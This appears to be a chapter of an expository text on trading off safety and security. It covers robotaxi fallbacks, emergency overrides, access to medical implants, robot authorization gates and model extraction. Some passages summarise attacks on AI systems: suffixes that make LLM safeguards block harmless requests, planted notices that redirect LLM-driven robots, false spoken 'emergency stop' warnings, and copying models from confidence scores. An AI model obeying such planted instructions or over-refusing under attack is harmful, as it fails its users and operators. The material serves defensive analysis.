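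Waiting is least risky at low speeds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows a car in automated parking that only appears to have left its permitted area, for instance because of a temporary location error, to continue once it has confirmed its position. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h, so they travel at most about 0.8 meters in a tenth of a second.

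### Stop or keep driving?

Some cars also rely on information that arrives by radio. Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding*, simulated a road on which automated cars receive messages about the state of the traffic lights. An attacker parked at an intersection floods the receivers with junk messages for 100 seconds, so that many genuine ones get lost. A car that has received no valid message for half a second prepares to switch to one of two fallbacks:

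- **Controlled stop.** The car brakes gently and waits before the stop line until fresh messages arrive.
- **Keep driving.** The car continues on its own sensors, which in this model cannot tell that the light is red.

Bello and colleagues completed 954 runs, varying the share of automated cars and the aggressiveness of the human drivers, and compared each attacked run with a matching run without an attack. The flood increased red-light running by automated cars by 68 percent when the fallback was to keep driving, and by 12 percent, which was not statistically significant, when it was a controlled stop. Near misses between crossing vehicles fell by 22 percent with the controlled stop and hardly changed when the cars kept driving. Hard braking rose by 18 percent with the controlled stop, which was borderline significant, and by 16 percent when the cars kept driving, which was not significant.

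The controlled stop was therefore safer in this model, but the model favors it in two ways. First, the cars cannot read the traffic light with a camera. If they could, they would have much less reason to stop when the messages ceased. Second, the safety metrics include dangerous encounters and red-light violations, but not the time an ambulance might lose behind waiting cars. The controlled stop also lets an attacker block the intersection for as long as the flood lasts.

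Messages were also lost without an attacker. As the share of automated cars rose from 10 to 90 percent, congestion on the radio channel reduced the proportion of messages delivered from 61 to 26 percent. A fallback that stops the car whenever messages are missing could cause many stops even without an attack, so the operator couldn't treat a stop as a sign of one.

### Is a blocked road better than a crash?

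A car that stops unnecessarily usually delays people by a few minutes, whereas a car that fails to stop may kill someone. Companies also have a commercial reason to accept unnecessary stops, because, as Wan and colleagues note, a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits and shut down a business. Accepting them seems right for an empty robotaxi with a cone on its hood on a quiet street. It would be a mistake to make such a car stop less readily for pedestrians in order to frustrate the protesters.

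The objection is weaker where a stop can cause a crash. The California State Assembly's paper cites an analysis in which 58 percent of the automated vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This doesn't show that unnecessary braking caused them, since drivers also run into cars that stop for good reasons. An NHTSA investigation provides stronger evidence. The agency opened it after complaints about inappropriate hard braking by Cruise cars and several rear-end collisions, and closed it in August 2024 after Cruise issued a software recall.

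Stopped cars have also delayed emergency services. Tandon and colleagues list a 2026 report from Austin that a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered it out of the way. The shooting left 3 people dead and 14 in the hospital. Their account does not attribute any death to the delay, but a stop can endanger people even without a collision. They also describe a 2023 incident in San Francisco in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in narrow streets and blocked traffic. Waymo cars also stopped on the road there when traffic signals went dark during the December 2025 blackout.

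These stops were all accidental. An attacker could cause one in a worse place, and Wan and colleagues mention highway exit ramps and the street in front of a fire station. The braking threshold given earlier, *B*/*H*, rises with *B*, the harm of braking. If engineers estimate *B* from ordinary traffic, the threshold will be too low in the places where an attacker would want the car to stop. Engineers should therefore require more evidence for an emergency stop on an exit ramp than on a residential street, and give higher priority to getting the car off the road before it stops in front of a fire station.

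It is hard to say how often attackers cause such stops. Until recently, California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about immobilized cars only from social media and the news. Under regulations the department finalized in April 2026, companies must report each case in which a driverless car gets stuck in an active lane and needs a person to retrieve or drive it, including how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking on faster roads. The Assembly's list of required details does not include whether somebody caused the stop on purpose, so the reports may measure the harm from stops better than the threat from attackers.

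### Refusals as safe stops

A language model's equivalent of a safe stop is a refusal. The safeguards that trigger refusals may be trained into the model or run as a separate content filter. Most security researchers who study these safeguards look for harmful requests that get through. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, instead tried to make safeguards block harmless requests, which denies service to legitimate users.

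In the main scenario, the attacker adds a short text, which need not contain an obviously harmful instruction, to the template that a user's software attaches to every request. An attacker who could inspect the safeguard's weights needed only about 30 characters to make Llama Guard 3, a screening model from Meta, block more than 97 percent of harmless requests. Without access to the weights, the attack made Llama Guard 3 block up to 87 percent of harmless requests, but OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked less than 16 percent. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the large difference between the two models suggests that a safeguard's vulnerability depends heavily on its design.

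An attacker who can alter the template could also break the user's software, but causing refusals may raise less suspicion because they look like the safeguard working normally. In a hospital, for example, staff might conclude that the model won't discuss drug doses and stop asking about them.

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defenses designed to stop harmful requests from slipping past safeguards. Both made the new attack less successful, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10 percent of harmless ones even when there was no attack.

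They also recommend ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing, and a manual check when a user notices many failed requests. These measures don't weaken the safeguard, so the designer can improve security without reducing safety. The measures are less useful if the triggering text arrives by prompt injection, which doesn't require access to the user's software.

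## Emergency override of driverless vehicles

When a driverless car stops in the wrong place, police officers and firefighters often reach it before the company's staff do. They may need to move it, get a passenger out, or keep it from driving into the scene of a fire, so safety requires that they be able to enter and control the car at once. Security requires that nobody else have this access, because it would let a thief drive off in the car or a robber reach the passenger. The requirements conflict when a real responder needs the car and has no quick way to prove who they are.

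### Waymo's protocol

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in San Francisco and other US cities, publishes instructions for responders. Under Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its modified Jaguar I-PACE, a responder proceeds as follows:

1. Open any door. The car does not drive itself while a door is open, so the responder leaves one open until the power is off.
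2. If the doors are locked, phone Waymo's hotline and ask staff to unlock them remotely. If the battery is heating up or there is smoke or fire, or if entry can't wait, break a window instead.
3. To take control of the car, call the hotline or press a disengage button on the steering wheel, which opens a voice call with Waymo's staff. Identify yourself, ask them to authorize manual mode, and give proof of identity if they request it.
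4. Check that manual mode is on by changing gear or switching the car off. Neither works in autonomous mode.
5. If the car will not switch off, open the hood and cut two cables of the 12-volt system, or disconnect the high-voltage battery under the rear seat.

Only some of these actions need Waymo's approval:

| Action | Waymo's approval | What an impostor would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open an unlocked door | Not needed | A car that stays where it is |
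| Break a window | Not needed | Access to the cabin, as with any car |
| Cut the 12-volt power | Not needed | A car that cannot shift out of Park |
| Have the doors unlocked remotely | Needed | Quiet access to the cabin |
| Switch to manual mode | Needed | A car they can drive away |

Stopping the car therefore requires no identity check, but driving it does. This split makes sense because an impostor can do more damage by driving the car than by stopping it. Someone who opens a door without good reason can block a lane, as the protesters did with traffic cones, while someone who obtains manual mode can steal the car or drive it into a crowd. Responders also have less time for an identity check when they need a car to stop, since a moving car can hit someone within seconds.

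Responders can't stop a moving car by opening a door, so Waymo relies on the car's own perception. Its sensors recognize responders and emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and lights, and the car pulls over when a police car behind it flashes its lights. This doesn't verify identity either, so an impostor with convincing lights could presumably stop the car too. Stopping an empty car would delay it by a few minutes. The greater danger is to a passenger, if the supposed officer then asks Waymo's staff to unlock the doors.

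It is unclear how strong the staff's check on callers is. The hotline number is public, and Waymo asks callers for their name, their agency, and the car's number, license plate and location. Anyone standing next to the car can read the plate, and the name of the local fire department is easy to find. A call from the steering wheel shows only that the caller is inside the car. None of this proves that the caller has any authority over the car, so the protection depends on the further proof that staff may request, which the guide doesn't specify.

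The fallback for a responder who cannot reach Waymo is crude. The guide tells responders to open the trunk before cutting the power, but the trunk's electric latch does not work in autonomous mode, so they would have to skip that step. Cutting the power also makes the car harder to move, because the parking brake needs the 12-volt supply to release. In an emergency, responders may move the car off the road by any appropriate means, though Waymo warns that this will probably damage the sensors. The damage is acceptable when an ambulance is waiting, but moving the car this way requires a suitable vehicle and some time.

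### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee that it should proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waited at intersections and in traffic lanes for responses.

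The California State Assembly reports 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Some accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for responders 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their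 depots in waves.

Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cars that people had to retrieve manually (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved most of them, but responders had to move two. A deputy fire chief said that firefighters can't always reach the company by phone, and that even when remote staff answer, they sometimes can't move the car.

Some experts suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection. Waymo later said that the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both the cars and the hotline. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose each operator clears one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute. The backlog then grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about 13 minutes to reach an operator.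 Even if arrivals then fall to 50 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 45 minutes.

Poor queueing can make this worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately would not find the right order. Smith also speculated that staff may have answered but that the cars rejected every action they suggested.

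The blackout was mainly a failure of capacity, since Waymo attributed the long holds to the volume of requests and not to checks on callers. It is still relevant to the conflict between safety and security because a responder needs a Waymo employee's approval to drive the car. The override is fail-secure, so when no employee answers, neither a firefighter nor a thief can drive the car. The emergencies that strand the most cars are also likely to produce the longest queues.

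Waymo has since updated its cars to cross dark intersections more decisively, and says it has trained more hotline staff and now sorts problems by priority. The software update probably matters most, because nobody has to override a car that doesn't stall.

### California's rules

California had already legislated. In response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, the legislature passed a bill known as AB 1777 in 2024, and most of its requirements took effect on July 1, 2026. FindLaw reproduces the resulting section of the Vehicle Code. A company that operates cars without a human driver on board must:

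- staff an emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and answer within 30 seconds;
- fit each car with a two-way voice link that reaches a remote operator within 30 seconds;
- give that operator the ability to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an "emergency geofencing message" from an official;
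- give police and firefighters access to the car's override system, if it has one, and train them to use it.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote these duties into its permit rules, adopted on April 28, 2026. Heavy trucks are exempt from several of them, but their operators must still answer an emergency line within 30 seconds.

The company must answer the call within 30 seconds, but the law sets no limit on how long the person who answers may then take to verify the caller and release the car. The two-minute deadline applies to sending the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. An earlier draft of the geofencing rule went further, but according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department cut it back after commenters objected that it exceeded the statute. The department's announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations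 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still describes a zone that cars already inside must exit and no others may enter.

An earlier draft of the rules also required a signal, visible from outside, showing that the car would remain stopped. The department dropped this requirement, and the city's transport agency, SFMTA, objected. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin that shows whether the autonomous system is engaged. A firefighter about to step in front of a stationary car therefore still has to open a door or call the company to be sure it won't pull away.

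### How officials prove who they are

The new provisions on the phone line, the voice link and geofencing set no method for authenticating the person who gives the order. Companies must publish a plan that explains how responders can approach the car, disconnect its power, tow it and free its passengers. California DMV's testing rules list the plan's required contents in detail, but these do not include how staff will verify a caller. The nearest thing to a security requirement is in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, under which a company certifies that its cars meet current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". This clearly covers a forged radio command, but it is less clear whether it covers a phone call that persuades an employee to send a genuine one.

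Geofencing messages are a bigger target, since one message can redirect every car in a neighborhood. The statute allows officials to send them by "commonly available communication methods", which could include an ordinary phone call or email. However, before sending the first one, an official notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information the official needs. A company could use this step to register the agency and issue it a password or a cryptographic key. The provision does not require this, so each company decides how strong the check is.

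Checking identity in advance avoids most of the conflict between safety and security. If the official already has a credential when the fire starts, software can check it in a second or two, whereas calling the agency back uses up part of the two minutes. Advance registration is harder for the firefighter standing beside a car, who may have come from another county to help. A hotline employee could confirm the firefighter's identity with the local dispatch center, but dispatchers are also busy during a blackout.

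### When an identity check is worth the delay

Let *q* be the share of requests that come from impostors, *H* the harm an impostor does if nobody checks, and *D* the harm of delaying a real responder while staff check. If the check never makes a mistake, it pays when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or equivalently *q* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

The table applies this to stopping and driving. The harm values are invented for illustration, and one unit is the harm of blocking a lane for a few minutes. A 30-second delay in stopping a moving car counts as 50 units, because the car may hit someone in that time. Once the car is stationary, each minute of delay in moving it counts as 5 units.

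| Request | *H* | Delay | *D* | The check pays if impostors make more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 30 seconds | 50 | 98% of requests |
| Drive | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 2.5 | 0.25% of requests |
| Drive | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 10 | 1% of requests |
| Drive | 1,000 | 53 minutes | 265 | 21% of requests |

Checking requests to stop the vehicle is worthwhile only if almost all of them are false, whereas a quick check on requests to drive it is worthwhile if as few as 1 in 400 are false. These results support Waymo's practice of treating the two kinds of request differently, and they would hold despite large errors in the numbers. Even if an impostor's stop did ten times as much harm, checking stop requests would be worthwhile only if more than 83 percent of them were false.

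Checking callers quickly becomes harder to justify as the wait grows. At 53 minutes, the check is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of callers are impostors, which seems unlikely for a hotline that mostly serves dispatchers and firefighters. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car and each minute of delay does 50 units of harm instead of 5, the threshold rises to 73 percent. A company should therefore decide in advance which checks its staff may skip when the queue gets long. For instance, it could accept calls from a known dispatch center without further questions.

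Two of the simplifications matter, because real checks make mistakes and wrongly turning away a responder can do more harm than the delay. Suppose a 30-second check catches 80 percent of impostors but also rejects 2 percent of real responders, who then lose the equivalent of 53 minutes. On average, the check causes 2.5 + 0.02 × 265 = 7.8 units of harm per real responder and prevents 800 units per impostor. The threshold rises from 0.25 percent to about 1 percent, mostly because of the false rejections.

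The share of impostors also depends on the check itself. Thieves may be staying away because they expect to fail, and more of them would call if they learned that the company had dropped the check. The relevant *q* is the share that would apply without the check, which the company can't observe while the check is in place. Seeing only 1 false request in 1,000 is therefore not enough to justify dropping even the 30-second check, though the formula appears to favor doing so. Approving every request and reviewing it later, as hospitals do with break-glass access to records, works less well here, because a hospital can discipline an employee but the company may never find a car thief.

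The calculation for stopping changes when somebody is in the car. If the impostor is a robber who wants to reach a passenger, *H* might be 200, and the threshold for a check on stopping falls to 20 percent. The car should still stop for flashing lights without waiting for staff to confirm them, because the robber also has to get in, and staff can check identity before they unlock the doors. The check does less harm once the car has stopped, but a responder who sees smoke should still break the window.

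Designers can also reduce *H* by offering less than full control. A 2026 California bill, SB 1246, proposed to require a manual override in every commercial driverless vehicle. As the California State Assembly describes it, responders, tow operators and company technicians could use the override to disable the vehicle, switch it off or put it in neutral. Several firefighters can push a car in neutral out of an ambulance's way, but a thief can't drive it away. If this lowered *H* from 1,000 to 20, a two-minute check would be worthwhile only if more than a third of requests were false, so the designer could reasonably omit it. However, a car in neutral can roll down one of San Francisco's hills, and impostors could pass more easily as tow operators than as firefighters because tow operators are a much larger and more varied group.

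## Emergency access to medical devices and robots

A firefighter who wants to drive a robotaxi must first persuade an employee by phone, but hospital staff often can't wait that long. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need the patient's allergy list within seconds, so most electronic record systems let staff bypass the permission check and account for it afterwards. This approach is much harder to apply to a pacemaker or a robot, because misuse can injure someone before anybody reviews it.

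### A bypass, a record and a review

**Break-glass access** lets a user bypass the normal permission check, but the access is recorded and later reviewed. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a proposal for a medical record on a card, describes the usual form, in which a clinician has to give a reason for the override and the system logs the access automatically.

The method relies on deterrence. Suppose a person gains *G* by misusing the bypass and loses *L* if punished, and the hospital detects and punishes misuse with probability *p*. The threat of punishment deters that person if

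*pL* > *G*.

A nurse who is curious about a neighbor's diagnosis gains little and could lose a job, so even a small *p* may be enough.

Heavy use of the bypass lowers *p*, because reviewers have more cases to examine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 employees, about 45 percent of users, opened about half of 100,000 patient records through the bypass. At five minutes per record, reviewing them all would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The figures don't show how many cases anyone reviewed, but they suggest that staff were using the emergency route for routine work, which makes real misuse harder to spot.

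Software can narrow the search for unauthorized access. In the first seven months of 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports that about half of them received an email warning the same night. Emergency access is harder to screen this way because a doctor from another department may have had a good reason to step in.

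Deterrence fails when the attacker is out of reach, as with a car thief. For someone who sends commands to an implant from across a train carriage, *p* is close to zero. Deterrence is also inadequate when the harm is irreversible, because punishing the attacker doesn't help a patient who has already died.

### Recognizing a rescuer

Pacemakers, defibrillators and neurostimulators (implants that stimulate nerves) have radio links that let doctors read and adjust them without surgery. *IMDfence* (Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis, 2020) considers attackers who use the link to change a patient's treatment, steal data, or drain the battery with repeated connection requests. A password would keep most of them out, but an unconscious patient can't tell it to a paramedic. According to *A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018), any qualified medic must be able to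 access the implant, even one the patient has never met, and the implant can't rely on an internet connection to check credentials.

The implant therefore needs a sign that a rescuer can produce and an attacker can't. Most proposals use physical closeness. Under a rule called touch-to-access, the implant gives access only to a device that touches the patient, usually for some time. Defenders of the rule argue that anyone who can touch the patient has easier ways to hurt them. However, a death caused by changing a pacemaker's settings may look natural, unlike a stabbing. *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) also objects that existing methods of enforcing the rule lack provable security and may be breached by new attacks.

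One way to prove contact is to derive a key from the heartbeat. The medic's reader and the implant measure it at different points on the body, and the implant grants access if the measurements agree. They never agree perfectly, so the designer has to tolerate some errors. Suppose each interval between beats supplies four unpredictable bits and the patient's heart beats once a second:

| Key length | Errors tolerated | Time to measure | Chance that a random guess succeeds |
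|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0 | 8 seconds | 1 in 4 billion |
| 32 bits | 4 | 8 seconds | 1 in 100,000 |
| 32 bits | 8 | 8 seconds | 1 in 290 |
| 64 bits | 16 | 16 seconds | 1 in 26,000 |

Tolerating more errors lets in more real medics with noisy readings, but also more attackers. A longer key recovers some of the security but takes more time. The method fails if the heart has stopped, and Siddiqi and colleagues note that neurostimulators would need significant modification to use a cardiac signal.

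A patient can instead wear a shield, such as the wristband described in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017), which blocks unauthorized devices until a paramedic takes it off. This is fail-safe, but it also leaves the implant unprotected whenever the patient forgets the wristband or an attacker removes it. *e-SAFE* (2018) uses the patient's phone for authentication, and a medic can unlock the phone with the unconscious patient's finger. Here a missing device blocks access instead of removing protection, so a medic who can't find the phone can't get in. *e-SAFE* leaves that case out of scope.

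The simplest proposal is to put the access code on a bracelet. The patient has to wear it all the time, and anybody who reads or steals it has the code. A tattooed code can't get lost, but it is hard to replace once somebody has photographed it. The POKs paper proposes requiring both the patient's card and an image of the patient's iris. A stolen card alone is then not enough, but a medic still needs to find the card.

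### A limited bypass for implants

Siddiqi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that true emergency access did not exist in commercial implants, partly because an ambulance can't carry a reader for every manufacturer's devices. As a crude substitute, most cardiac implants responded to a nearby magnet by disabling therapy or switching to a default behavior, without any identity check. An impostor with a magnet can trigger only these responses, just as an impostor can do little with a robotaxi that only lets them shift it into neutral. But disabling a defibrillator is dangerous if the patient then needs a shock, and Siddiqi and colleagues warn that an attacker with a strong magnet could do this on public transport.

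Their own protocol, IMDfence, offers more control and keeps a record:

1. At the start of a shift, a hospital server checks the paramedic's smart card and the reader over the internet.
2. In an emergency, the paramedic enters a PIN and holds the reader against the patient's skin near the implant.
3. The implant sends a temporary key through the skin. It then accepts encrypted radio commands, but only those that a paramedic may give.
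4. The card signs each command, and the implant stores the command and the signature.

This is break-glass access with a narrower bypass, and the record is hard to erase. If the record has 32 kilobytes of storage, a malicious user would have to send 456 more commands to overwrite the evidence of one. But the implant can't check the signatures, because the protocol doesn't give it the cryptography and certificates it would need. Siddiqi and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider with a forged reader could leave a bogus signature, so the record is better evidence against a paramedic who made a mistake than against an attacker who planned ahead.

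The protocol also assumes that patients will push away a stranger who tries to place a reader on their skin when there is no emergency, which a patient asleep on a train can't do. For less critical implants, Siddiqi and colleagues propose a version that needs no smart card. This version is easier for paramedics but leaves no signed record of who gave the commands.

### US guidance and insulin pumps

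The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its cybersecurity guidance for medical devices in February 2026, replacing references to an old quality regulation (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). The nonbinding guidance recommends that devices "deny by default", and its recommended controls for authentication and authorization include no emergency bypass. A manufacturer that wants a bypass has to design and justify it. FDA recommends assessing safety and security risks separately, with a method for carrying security risks over into the safety assessment.

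Some of FDA's other advice is compatible with touch-to-access. Where unauthenticated behavior could cause harm, FDA recommends requiring an additional physical action, such as pressing a momentary switch. It also accepts that a programmer could receive greater privileges through a very short-range signal that an ordinary radio device can't produce. The closest thing to break-glass access is an exception that lets a device return to an older, less protected software version only when this is absolutely necessary for safety. The event should be logged.

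The FDA also addresses automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. It recommends authenticating the connection between them, because forged readings could harm the patient, and asks manufacturers to consider what a device should do when authentication fails. An attacker can cause an overdose if the pump acts on unverified readings, but if the pump stops delivering insulin, the patient is safe for a while and may become seriously ill after many hours. A preset background dose with an alarm is usually a better fallback.

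A controller that learns from a patient's past readings should also avoid learning from readings that fail authentication, because forged ones could distort doses long after the attack has ended.

A bystander who finds a patient unconscious from low blood sugar should be able to stop the insulin pump by hand without a password, since a short pause does little harm. But the pump should sound an alarm if nobody restarts it, because a long pause is dangerous whether a rescuer or an attacker caused it.

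### Robots with signed missions

Some robots use a language model to turn a spoken request into a series of actions. Suppose a nurse asks one to bring medicine to Station 101, and on the way it passes a printed notice with an instruction to deliver everything to Station 103. Driving to Station 103 may be physically safe, but nobody with authority asked the robot to go there.

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose a gate that checks each action against a mission the operator has cryptographically signed. The mission lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, limits and times. The language model can propose anything, but neither it nor a notice read by the robot's camera can change the mission. A separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot acts only if both gates approve.

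The authorization gate fails closed, so a crash could leave the robot unable to help in an emergency. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest a separate policy that pre-authorizes a few actions, each only under narrow conditions: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Each entry in the gate's log depends on the previous one, so tampering is detectable if a copy of the latest entry's digest is kept elsewhere.

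In a test with hand-written actions, a safety gate alone accepted all 11 unauthorized actions. Adding an authorization gate blocked all 11 and still let through 7 legitimate actions. Chepuri and Srivastava then ran 240 trials with planted text or speech meant to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of its 120 trials, and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of its 120. The authorization gate rejected all 109 of these actions.

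This is good evidence that the gate doesn't depend on a well-behaved model, but the evidence that it allows legitimate actions is much weaker. A gate that wrongly rejected a third of legitimate actions would still allow seven in a row about 6 percent of the time. The experiments also used symbolic actions instead of a moving robot and did not test the emergency set.

In an early trial, the gate accepted an unauthorized return to base. Its designers had meant to allow this only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but they had left that condition out of the policy, which the gate enforced correctly. Once they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A missing condition in the emergency set would be worse, because those actions need no signed mission.

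### When the emergency action does harm

Stopping seems the safest action to pre-authorize, but outsiders may be able to trigger it with false warnings. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this by giving four models household tasks, pictures of simulated homes, and transcripts of nearby speech with short false warnings inserted, such as "emergency stop". When the models' instructions treated audio as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45 to 84 percent of trials, depending on the model.

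Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced this to between 2 and 30 percent, but all four then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazard warnings. One of them, Qwen3-VL, rarely stopped but kept acknowledging the false warnings instead of working, so the attack still disrupted 98 percent of its trials. A more capable model alone wouldn't solve this, because true and false warnings can have exactly the same words.

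Other evidence can help a robot reject false reports. Across all models and instructions, a false report of an overheating motor stopped the robot in 10.9 percent of trials, but a false report of a spill on the floor did so in 2.4 percent. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to the camera, which can show that the floor is dry but can't show the inside of the motor. Giving the robot the motor's temperature reading would let it check that warning too.

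The other emergency actions can also do harm, as these hypothetical cases show:

| Action | Helps when | Harms when | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A person steps in front of the robot | The robot is blocking a fire exit | Move slowly out of the exit, then stop |
| Release force | A gripper is crushing a hand | The gripper is supporting a patient | Lower the patient before letting go |
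| Return to a safe position | The battery is low | The robot is carrying urgent medicine | Require a trusted low-battery reading |
| Call for help | The robot is stuck | False alarms teach staff to ignore it | Combine repeated calls |

Suppose a robot is lifting a patient out of bed and somebody shouts that it is crushing her. The robot should let go if this is true, but letting go will drop her if it is false. A rule that allows release only when something else supports her weight prevents the fall, but it also stops the robot from letting go when it really is crushing her. Requiring signed commands doesn't solve this, because the person shouting may be a visitor who has no credentials but is telling the truth.

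Lowering her slowly is better than letting go or continuing to lift. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is false. Suppose that dropping her or continuing to crush her does 100 units of harm, and that lowering her does 10 units whether or not the warning is true. The expected harm is then 100*q* for letting go and 100(1 − *q*) for continuing to lift. Lowering her is best whenever *q* is between 10 and 90 percent, so the robot needs little information about who is shouting. This works only while the bed is still underneath her. After that, a nurse should stay within reach of a physical control that can loosen the robot's grip while the robot still supports her weight.

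## Confidence scores that reveal the model

Authentication can keep strangers from driving a robotaxi or reprogramming a pacemaker, but it helps less with a model like the skin lesion classifier described earlier, because the attacker may be a paying customer. Many models return a **confidence score** with each answer, an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. An attacker can use each score to write an equation about the model's weights and as a hint about its training data.

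### What safety engineers do with the score

A score is useful only if it is **calibrated**, meaning that answers with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Engineers check this by grouping past answers by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The average gap between the two is called the calibration error.

With a calibrated model, a hospital can pass doubtful cases to a physician. Suppose the model classifies 1,000 skin images, 900 with 99 percent confidence and 100 with 70 percent. It should make about 9 errors among the 900 and 30 among the 100. A physician who reviews only the 100 doubtful images would see about 30 of the 39 expected errors. Without scores, the hospital would have to pick 100 images at random, which would contain about 4 errors.

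Scores also help engineers notice **drift**, a change in the inputs since training. If the model's average confidence falls from 96 percent to 85 percent after the hospital buys a new camera, the staff can investigate without waiting for biopsy results. This check can miss drift, because a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images.

### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. The sum equals the log-odds of *p*, so with two features

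ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

An attacker who can choose the inputs needs only three queries:

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Exact answer | Log-odds | Rounded answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

At (0, 0) the log-odds equal *b*, so *b* = −1. At (1, 0) they equal *w*₁ + *b*, so *w*₁ = 2. At (0, 1) they equal *w*₂ + *b*, so *w*₂ = −1. The attacker now knows all three of the model's parameters.

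With answers rounded to one decimal, the same steps give a *b* of about −0.85, a *w*₁ of 1.69 and a *w*₂ of −1.35. This copy is inaccurate but still useful, because its yes-or-no answers match the original's on about 91 percent of inputs if both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This share is the copy's **fidelity**.

A logistic regression with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns. Each exact score gives one equation, so *d* + 1 scores are enough to solve for them if the equations are independent. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a higher training cost doesn't necessarily make a model more expensive to copy.

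Attackers also copy models for reasons other than avoiding fees. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that a copy can help an attacker infer sensitive data or prepare further attacks. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a face recognition model trained on 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces directly from the model would have taken about 800,000 queries. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy, and the results looked the same.

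### Why deep networks are harder to copy

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron outputs zero until the weighted sum of its inputs becomes positive. The network therefore behaves like a linear model only within small regions, and the equations change whenever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who wants the exact weights has to find these switching points, solve for one layer, and use the result to attack the next, so errors in an early layer carry over into later ones.

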